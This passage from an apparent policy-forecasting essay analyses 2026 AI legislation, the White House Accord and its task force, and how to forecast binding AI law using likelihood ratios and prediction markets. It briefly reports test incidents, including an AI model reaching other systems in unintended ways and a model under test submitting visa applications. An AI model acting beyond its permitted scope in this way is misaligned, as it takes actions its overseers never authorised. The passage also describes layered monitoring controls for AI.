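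Outside the leadership, some Republicans and Democrats were enthusiastic about AI legislation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced models. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both appeared at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and the Republican John Kennedy was about to introduce a "kill switch" bill. None of these bills had a timetable, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

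On the morning of 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) called the window before the midterms "essentially shut" in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, a report for the news site Semafor. Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent that day for the bill, which would have required a kill switch under the companies' control. Kennedy said any broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably in the lame-duck session too. This forecast served Kennedy's interests because it made the narrow bill look like the only practical choice. It was right about the period before the midterms, and the lame-duck prediction can be checked when this Congress ends on 3 January. By 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

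The reported outlook went from "gains momentum" to "essentially shut" in six days, but the main obstacles were the same on both dates. On 10 September, the election was less than eight weeks away, the Senate negotiators hadn't published a text, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that would handle it, wasn't part of the talks. Bills that did have text lacked support from the leaders. An observer who had checked these facts that day would have rated a federal law before November as very unlikely, despite the headlines. The companies' conduct was the misleading sign, as it had been in 2023, because there was again no agreed text for them to support or oppose.

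### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Johnson had also announced on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. Two weeks later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino lists its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including whether it gets into other systems in unintended ways.
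2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else.

The reference to unintended access matches the summer's test incidents. The accord created no legal duties, although its text says some measures might eventually belong in law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

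The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in federal documents will now drop even if official attention doesn't, so a count used to track attention has to include both terms.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and two other officials, and its members also include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A few days later, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton might let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation. American stockbrokers have one that can fine and expel its members, but much of its power comes from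 securities law and from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises it and which Clayton used to chair. An AI version with similar powers would probably need a statute, which would take the question back to Congress.

The task force first acted after an incident. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification. On 15 October it formally adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work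 with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a defence official, is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the companies again. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
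| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee review of compliance |

The order of these dates makes the first audit weak. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check, and its board can review compliance on the day those standards start. No date is set for finishing or publishing an audit. The wording on the board review is also softer. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold it. Still, the dates make the promises easier to check, and by early January anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies for the name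 of its auditor.

### The readings for 2026

The table uses the same five signs as the one for 2022 to 2025. "Binding" means that the measure imposed or changed legal duties on AI developers or users.

| Episode | Incident | Public attention | Calendar and party control | Ready proposal | Industry | Outcome by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK response to Grok (tighter) | Yes | Brief spike | Yes | Yes | X against | 4 in February, binding |
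| EU ban on AI for making intimate images (tighter) | Yes | Brief spike | Yes | Yes | Little opposition | 5, binding |
| EU delay to high-risk rules (looser) | No | Flat | Yes | Yes | For | 5, binding |
| June order on early access (tighter) | Partly | Flat | Yes | Yes | Split | 4, not binding on developers |
| Export controls on Anthropic (tighter) | Partly, in private | Flat | Yes | Existing power | Anthropic against | 4, binding, lifted by 1 July |
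| Federal preemption law (looser) | No | Flat | Mixed | Yes | Mostly for | 2 |
| Senate safety bill in September (tighter) | Partly | Spike in news | No | Partly | For, in general terms | 1, never introduced |
| Accord and task force (tighter) | Partly | Spike in news | Yes | Partly | For | 4, not binding |

In six of the eight episodes, the people who had to approve the measure favoured it or faced a deadline, and all six reached step 4 or 5. Neither of the other two did. Including the earlier episodes, 13 of the 14 that met this condition reached step 4 or 5, compared with 1 of the other 5. This comparison is partly circular, because when one official acts alone, the action itself is often the best evidence that the official favoured it. The two EU rows also belong to one set of amendments, so they are not independent cases. A fair test would need ratings made before the outcome, and in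 early June few people would have rated the Commerce Department a "yes".

The amount of warning varied a great deal:

| Outcome | First specific public sign | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| EU delay, agreed 7 May | Commission proposal, 19 November 2025 | 169 days |
| UK offence, early February | Minister's promise in January | About 4 weeks |
| Accord, 29 September | Speaker's announcement of a meeting, 15 September | 14 days |
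| June order, 2 June | Leaked draft, 22 May | 11 days |
| Export controls, 12 June | None | 0 days |

Measures that need more people's agreement come with more warning, which is consistent with the friction model. In Washington in 2026, outsiders had the least chance to influence the actions that came fastest.

### Closed, or moved to the White House

Semafor was right about the prospects for a law before the midterms, but "closing" suggests that one had been within reach. Congress had little time, no agreed Senate text and a hostile Speaker throughout. News coverage rose and fell that week, while the chance of a law barely changed.

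The other reading, that the window moved from Congress to the White House, has some support, but the window at the White House was already open. The White House had signed the June order and sent the June letter before the September warnings, when its concern was hacking. The change in September was mostly that the companies took their request there. The accord came 13 days after Semafor's report, and the companies that had asked Congress for rules sent their executives to sign it, which Baumgartner and Jones would recognise as a change of venue. The response also became milder, from a government order that shut down two products to pledges that the companies helped to write.

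There was no sign by early December that the accord had closed the window in Congress. A signed accord with a task force could easily have persuaded members that the problem was dealt with, which is one of Kingdon's reasons for a window closing, but by then members had published three demanding proposals on frontier AI. The Democratic victory in November probably explains much of that activity, however, so the accord may still have calmed Republicans. The task force's 120 days run until mid-February, which gives any Republican who wants to delay a reason to wait for its report.

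September counts as a false alarm so far, but that would change if a statute responding to the September warnings is enacted by September 2028.

### Alarm without a disaster

The September warnings tested whether alarm from the people who build AI could serve as a focusing event. Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser, argued in October that industries don't normally warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe, and that when one does, the debate about whether government should act ought to be over (Baird 2026, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*). Baird wanted Congress to create a commission that would report within six months.

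The warnings had some of the effects expected of an event that opens a policy window. They drew news coverage, prompted senators to bring forward bills and led a president who had called the issue a "hoax" to sign something within weeks. Their effect on bills looks similar to the effect of mass shootings on gun bills.

The later steps in Birkland's sequence were missing. There was no dispute over blame, because nobody had been hurt and the companies were warning about their own products. Johnson could therefore reply that the companies should slow down if they were worried, which he couldn't have said to the owners of Alaskan fishing boats. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected Trump's "hoax" description, also wanted the industry to work out its own rules first. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as running into "political intransigence".

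Two other episodes help show what the September warnings lacked. Grok's images had victims and an obvious culprit, and they led to binding change in Britain within about six weeks. The Commerce Department's letter involved no victims or public alarm, but someone whom officials trusted had shown them a specific flaw in a specific product, and one department had the power to act. The general warnings from well-placed people pointed to neither victims nor a specific flaw. This comparison rests on three cases that differ in other ways, including the country and the cost of acting. Events also played a part in September, because test incidents had been accumulating since the summer and shaped the accord's text.

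Under the friction model, the warnings can still add to the pressure for a law even though they haven't produced one. When the next incident happens, Congress will already have heard the companies ask for rules. An executive who testified that a product was dangerous would also find it harder to call the next accident unforeseeable.

### Which outcomes are binding

Several binding measures from 2026 are in place. Britain's offence covers people who create intimate images without consent, and the EU's new ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers the AI systems that make them. The EU's delay of the high-risk duties is also binding, because nobody can enforce them before the new dates. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic by two votes to one in September, and the designation still restricts the company's government business. Texas has paused data-centre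 construction, but that concerns buildings and power supplies.

The Commerce Department's letter was binding while it was in force. Its lasting effect is that every developer now knows the government might use export controls this way. No court has decided whether the law allows it, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported concern among developers and their customers about how far the government might intervene.

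The rest is voluntary for AI companies. The June order mostly binds federal agencies, and companies face no penalty for ignoring the access framework, the accord, the task force's demand for prompt reports or the December deadlines. No federal measure from 2026 that is still in force requires a frontier developer to test a model, admit an auditor or report an incident. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but the legislature passed it in 2025.

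A voluntary promise can gain some legal force without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated a company's broken public promises, about privacy for example, as a deceptive practice it can punish. Ferguson chairs the commission and helps lead the task force. If a company told customers that an outside auditor was monitoring its models but had never hired one, the commission could bring a case. It has not said it would, and the accord's vague terms would make most breaches hard to prove, but "hire an external auditor by 31 December" is specific enough to check.

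## Combining the signs into a forecast

An observer who tracks all five signs should use them to estimate the probability of a specific event by a specific date, because that forecast can be checked. A conclusion like "the window seems to be open" is too vague to be proved wrong.

### From a base rate to a probability

The forecaster starts by writing down the outcome and the deadline. For 2027, the question could be whether a federal statute imposing binding safety duties on frontier AI developers becomes law by 31 December, even if the duties take effect later.

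The next step is to estimate the base rate, which is how often such an event happens across all comparable periods, including those with little activity. Congress passed no law of this kind from 2016 to 2025, but that doesn't mean the chance is zero. Laplace's rule, a common correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 8 per cent a year. Starting the count in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, gives 1/5, or 20 per cent, so the choice of years can matter more than any sign. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests another possible comparison: new technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, for which Congress has had to decide whether to preempt state law. Using it would require a list of the technologies that Congress considered and then left alone.

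Each sign then changes the estimate by its likelihood ratio (*LR*), which is how much more often the sign appears when a law is coming than when none is:

*odds after* = *odds before* × *LR*₁ × *LR*₂

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the base rate is 5 per cent, so 100 of 2,000 years like the one ahead produce a law. A committee holds a markup on a frontier AI bill in 60 of those 100 years and in 380 of the other 1,900. Markups occur in 60 per cent of years with a law and 20 per cent of years without one, a likelihood ratio of 3. Of the 440 years with a markup, 60 end in a law, so a markup raises the estimated probability of a law from 5 to about 14 per cent.

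Suppose the next sign has a ratio of 2, because a leading developer endorses the bill's text in half of the years with a markup and a law, and in a quarter of the years with a markup but no law. That leaves 30 years with a law and 95 without, so the chance of a law is 30 out of 125, or 24 per cent.

The 24 per cent forecast is right only if the second sign provides information that the first does not. If the company endorses every bill that reaches a markup, the endorsement appears in all 440 years and the forecast stays at 14 per cent. Most pairs of real signs fall between these two cases.

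The absence of a sign is also evidence. A year without a markup has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 (40 per cent to 80 per cent), which lowers the 5 per cent forecast to 2.6 per cent. If forecasters update only when something happens, their forecasts will drift upwards, because news reports rarely mention that no markup was scheduled.

### Signs that move together

Forecasters are most likely to double-count incidents, news coverage and polls. The Grok scandal produced harm, headlines and promises from ministers within days, all from one cause. If each of three such signs has a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying the ratios raises a 5 per cent forecast to about 30 per cent, while counting them as one sign raises it to about 10 per cent.

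The simplest remedy is to give the whole group a single ratio, then check whether any sign in it goes beyond what the first event would have produced. For example, a rise in Gallup's technology category adds little in the month after an AI disaster but would be new evidence in a month without one.

The other signs overlap as well. The Democratic victory did much to make the November text of the FRONTIER Act more demanding, so the two signs are partly the same evidence. Signs that run against what the others predict, such as a Republican sponsoring a strict bill just after the party has lost Congress, deserve more weight.

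### What models of bill passage add

Statistical models can supply a base rate for individual bills. Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, trained a model on past Congresses, predicted every bill in the next one, and repeated this for the seven Congresses from 2001 to 2015. Of 68,863 bills, just under 4 per cent became law. Anyone who predicted that every bill would fail would have been right 96 per cent of the time and learned nothing, so Nay scored the probabilities themselves. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast *p* and the result *o*, where *o* is 1 if the bill became law and 0 if it didn't:

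*Brier* = [(*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²]/*N*

Lower scores are better.

| Information used | Score at introduction | Score with the latest version of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Text only | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Context only (sponsor, committee, month and so on) | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Text and context | 0.029 | 0.021 |

At a bill's introduction, the full model improved on the base rate by about 17 per cent, and the bill's wording did not improve the forecast without its context. *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya* (Babafemi and Akinfaderin, 2020) also found a bill's text less relevant than its category and the year and month of its introduction. These results support the emphasis on the calendar in the AI cases.

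Using the latest version of each bill gave an improvement of 40 per cent, but much of that probably comes too late to be useful. Nay notes that 87 per cent of bills never change after introduction because they go no further, so a revised text is a sign that a committee has already acted.

A bill's title can also mislead forecasters. The Affordable Care Act passed under the number of a bill about housing taxes for service members, and the 21st Century Cures Act began as a bill on tsunami warnings. The first federal law on frontier AI may likewise pass inside a bill about something else, so the forecaster should define the outcome by what the law does rather than by its title or number.

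The Brier score also works for one person's record. If no law passes, a forecast of 24 per cent scores 0.058 and one of 5 per cent scores 0.0025. But a single result can't show which forecaster is better. If the true chance is 5 per cent each time, it takes about 21 independent questions for the gap between their average scores to reach two standard errors. Federal AI policy doesn't produce that many in a decade, so forecasters need to practise on state bills and on smaller questions, such as whether a committee will hold a markup by June.

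Few people who write about AI policy keep such a record. State of AI, which published *Federal vs state AI regulation*, is an exception. It predicted an executive order against state AI laws, and Trump signed one within two months. It grades each year's predictions in the next year's report.

### Hits and false alarms in the AI cases

The 19 episodes from 2022 to 2026 allow a rough estimate of each sign's likelihood ratio. Binding change, the outcome being forecast, followed in 11 of the episodes. Trump's December 2025 order against state laws doesn't count as binding change, because it left every state law in force. The June 2026 order and the accord don't count either. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic does, although it was in effect for only 19 days.

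A hit means the sign was present and binding change followed, and a miss means binding change came without it. "Partly" counts as present, as does any rise or spike in attention. An existing legal power counts as a ready proposal, and "little opposition" counts as industry support.

| Sign | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Absent, and no binding change | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
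| Incident | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Public attention | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Calendar and party control | 10 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Ready proposal | 10 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Industry support | 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.4 |

For the calendar, for example, the ratio is 10/11 divided by 4/8, or 1.8.

None of these signs is strong by itself. If the first four were all present and independent, they would raise a base rate of 8 per cent to about 23 per cent, or to 20 per cent if incidents and attention are counted as one sign. An unfavourable calendar has a larger effect in the other direction. Its likelihood ratio of 0.18 cuts 8 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

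Three of the calendar's four false alarms were documents that Trump signed. A willing president is likely to take executive action, but that action may not bind anyone in the industry. Counting any executive action or statute as the outcome, binding or not, raises the calendar's ratio from 1.8 to 4.6, so a forecaster who doesn't define the outcome precisely can make the same sign look weak or strong.

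Industry support was associated with failure more often than with success. This is probably because companies tend to back voluntary measures and general principles, which usually end without binding change, and not because support harms a bill.

These figures are sensitive to individual ratings. The ratio for incidents is 1.2 only because the DeepSeek shock and Mythos both count as partial incidents. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces the White House's reversal to Anthropic's announcement in April that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview, which another rater could reasonably say wasn't an incident. Changing the incident rating for the June order to "no" raises the ratio to 1.8. Changing DeepSeek's rating to "no" instead lowers it to just under 1, which would make an incident very slight evidence against a proposal's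 success. Binding change followed all three clear incidents, but three cases are too few to support a ratio, and in each one legislators already had a bill or law to use.

Some of the 19 episodes are also linked, so they aren't all separate tests. SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act belong to one line of bills, and the moratorium, the December 2025 order and the 2026 preemption bills belong to one campaign. Merging linked cases like these leaves about a dozen. Even if all 19 were independent, a split as lopsided as the calendar's would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

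The biggest problem is probably that the tables omit nearly all the bills that failed. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024, when one party controlled most state governments. Most of the bills died, many of them under a favourable calendar. Including them would add to the calendar's false alarms and might also make incidents look like a better predictor, since few of those bills were prompted by one. The cases do support two cautious conclusions, that an unfavourable calendar is a good reason to expect no action and that general industry support is weak evidence that action will follow.

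### What crowds and markets expected

Several websites collect forecasts or bets on AI legislation. On a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30 per cent.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* is a good example of a precisely defined outcome. It counted only federal laws enacted before 1 January 2026 with binding provisions aimed at AI, and excluded executive orders, research funding and study committees. The crowd's estimate ended at 1 per cent, down from about 4 per cent in early May 2025, a starting figure inferred from the later change recorded in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. A similar contract in Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* (2025) stayed open after Trump signed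 the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because that law covers the publication of fake images and does not regulate language models.

The crowd forecast for Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) was 59 per cent soon after the question opened, up from about 31 per cent a day earlier. The question resolved yes after Governor Hochul signed the bill that December.

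Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, Miller's *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (2026), and ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* give prices for the 2026 contracts on the market Polymarket. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* give prices from its competitor Kalshi. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* collects forecasts with no money at stake, and Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* uses play money.

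| Question | Platform | Date | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law regulating AI by the end of 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | Early May 2025 | About 4% | No |
| RAISE Act becomes law by 7 February 2026 | Good Judgment Open | Around December 2025 | 59% | Yes |
| Federal preemption law by 3 January 2027 | Manifold | About November 2025 | 38% | Open |
| Law restricting products that use language models by 1 January 2027 | Kalshi | About March 2026 | 32% | Open |
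| The same | Kalshi | 3 June 2026 | 17% | Open |
| Federal AI safety bill enacted by the end of 2026 | Polymarket | May 2026 | 30% | Open |
| The same | Polymarket | 30 May 2026 | 13% | Open |
| The same | Polymarket | 3 June 2026 | 9% | Open |
| Statute or executive order with a new safety requirement for private developers in 2026 | Metaculus | About July 2026 | 21% | Open |

The open questions will almost certainly resolve to "no" unless the lame-duck session produces a surprise. That would make the early 2026 prices look too high, but a few related questions can't show whether the platforms are accurate, because all the federal ones depend on the same Congress and are close to a single test.

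The forecasts varied in early summer partly because the questions were different. Kalshi's rules count a law that bars companies from using language models for a particular purpose, such as talking to customers, so a narrow law on chatbots might be enough. Metaculus counts executive orders, but only if they impose a requirement on private companies. The export-control letter to Anthropic was neither a statute nor an executive order, so a forecaster who predicted it would have received no credit on any of these questions.

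Thin trading explains more of the mispricing. When the Polymarket contract was at 30 cents, Orrery listed about $1,900 available to trade and no trades in the previous 24 hours. A sceptic could have bought "no" at about 70 cents and made a 43 per cent profit by the new year, but only on a small sum, so few people had a reason to correct the price.

Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30?* shows both problems. On 31 May, nine days after Politico published the draft order, the price fell from 73 to 18 cents within an hour. It reached 94 cents on 2 June, the day Trump signed, and was down to 60 on 4 June. Of the $62,100 bet on the question in total, $61,100 came in the last 24 hours of that period, so the earlier prices were based on only about $1,000 of bets.

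The fall after the signing came from the contract's wording, which required a federal process for reviewing or approving the public release of new models. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*, but the framework in the final order was voluntary. Traders knew what Trump had signed but disagreed about whether it met the contract's requirement.

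Market prices are therefore most useful as a check on a forecast. A forecaster who estimates 30 per cent and finds a market at 9 per cent should reread the contract's rules, see how much money is behind the price, and then look for facts that other traders may know.

### Statements that a window is open or closing

People who work on AI policy often announce that a window is open, narrowing or about to shut, and most of them want something to happen before it closes.

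*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the more careful arguments that the chance to set rules for AI "may not remain open indefinitely". It draws on the history of the internet, whose basic design dates from a time when a small, trusted community used it. In 1988 a student's runaway program, the Morris worm, compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day, but by then the insecure design was hard to change.

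Kauffman reports in *Congress urged to act as AI policy crossroads nears* on an August 2025 discussion at the McCrary Institute, a security policy centre. The policy adviser Sarah Beth Jansen thought the stars were "aligning" and expected this to push Congress forward. Later that year, the legal research group LawAI was less hopeful, judging that the chance for a federal deal would most likely produce nothing. After the June 2026 order, Loughlin and Roehrenbeck suggested in *The narrowing window for AI policy*, a podcast from the law firm Hogan Lovells, that companies might have less time than they thought to influence the new framework.

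| Speaker and date | Claim | Interest | Outcome by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, June 2025 | California has a window that may not last | The governor requested the report | SB 53 signed that September |
| Jansen, August 2025 | Congress will have an impetus to act | Washington policy adviser | No major federal AI law |
| LawAI, late 2025 | A federal deal will probably not happen | Research group on AI law | No deal |
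| Loughlin and Roehrenbeck, June 2026 | The time to influence the framework may be short | Lawyers who advise companies | Officials reportedly finished in about two months |
| Lehane, September 2026 | Congress must act before it adjourns | OpenAI's lobbyist | No law |
| Everett and Gold, 16 September 2026 | The window before the midterms is essentially shut | Reporters, quoting a senator with a bill of his own | No law |

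The pessimists about Congress were right, but that is little evidence of skill, because anyone who had said "Congress won't act" every month since 2022 would have done equally well on frontier AI. The optimistic claim that came true was about a state where one party controlled the government and a sponsor was already rewriting a bill. Jansen did better with the narrower prediction that the fight over a moratorium on state laws would continue.

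Many of these statements can't be proven wrong. Someone who says "the window is closing" without giving a date can credit the urgency if a law passes and say the window closed if none does. *Congress needs an AI framework now*, an August 2026 opinion piece in Fortune, likewise said that "the moment is urgent". Its complaint that the argument over preemption was using up political capital is more useful, because an observer can check whether negotiators drop the subject.

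Statements like these can also help bring about what they describe. The California report was part of the reason the window produced a law, since Wiener built SB 53 around it. Likewise, a senator who hears that a bill is "impossible" this year has less reason to spend time on it.

It is hard to tell how often a statement about a policy window affects the window itself, but checking what changed afterward helps. Semafor's report that the window was shut probably described the situation more than it caused it, because Johnson, Thune and Barrasso had all made their doubts public the day before. The case for an effect would be stronger if sponsors had withdrawn in the week after the report and named it as their reason. Forecasters who also campaign face the same problem with their own forecasts, and can avoid it by giving a dated copy to someone else and publishing it after the deadline.

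It is too early to check two claims about the new Congress. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Congress has an opening for light rules because its bills must survive a veto. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells its clients that it expects AI to top the agenda in January.

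### What to watch in 2027

By WilmerHale's count in mid-November, Democrats had won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and held 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few still undecided. On those figures, Democrats need 5 Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican House members to override a veto.

| Sign | When to check | Reading that suggests opening | Reading that suggests closing |
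|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | The first few weeks after any serious event | Identifiable victims, and officials who blame how a company built or released its model | Officials blame a criminal user or a foreign government |
| Public attention | Monthly, in Gallup's open question | Technology at 3 per cent or more for two months in a row | Technology still at 1 per cent or less by the summer |
| Calendar and party control | January, 12 February and the August recess | Several Republicans sponsor the SAFE AI Act, and a committee marks up a frontier bill before August | Only Democrats sponsor it, the president threatens a veto, or August arrives without a markup |
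| Ready proposal | By early summer | A committee chair adopts one text and a senator introduces a companion bill | Three rival bills remain, with no agreed text |
| Industry | Before each committee vote | A leading developer endorses a specific bill that leaves stronger state laws in place | Companies cite the accord as a reason to wait |

The calendar row deserves the most weight, and within it the Republican sponsors and the president's position matter more than the Democrats' enthusiasm. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had already called for "decisive congressional action immediately" in September, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), so a date for a floor vote would change the forecast much more than another speech from him.

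A window for looser rules needs its own forecast. The sign to look for is the leaders of all the relevant committees accepting a preemption clause in the defence authorisation bill. A broad clause attached to weak federal duties could open this window and close the window for tighter rules at the same time.

New company pledges may become rarer because WilmerHale is telling clients to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" that Congress and state attorneys general could later hold against them. A drop for that reason would reflect legal caution and would be weak evidence of whether companies oppose a law.

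The forecaster should record a first probability in early January, before the reintroduced bills attract sponsors, and revise it after the task force's deadline on 12 February and again when the August recess begins. If the probability is still rising in September and no committee has marked up any of the bills, the increase is probably due mostly to attention to the issue.
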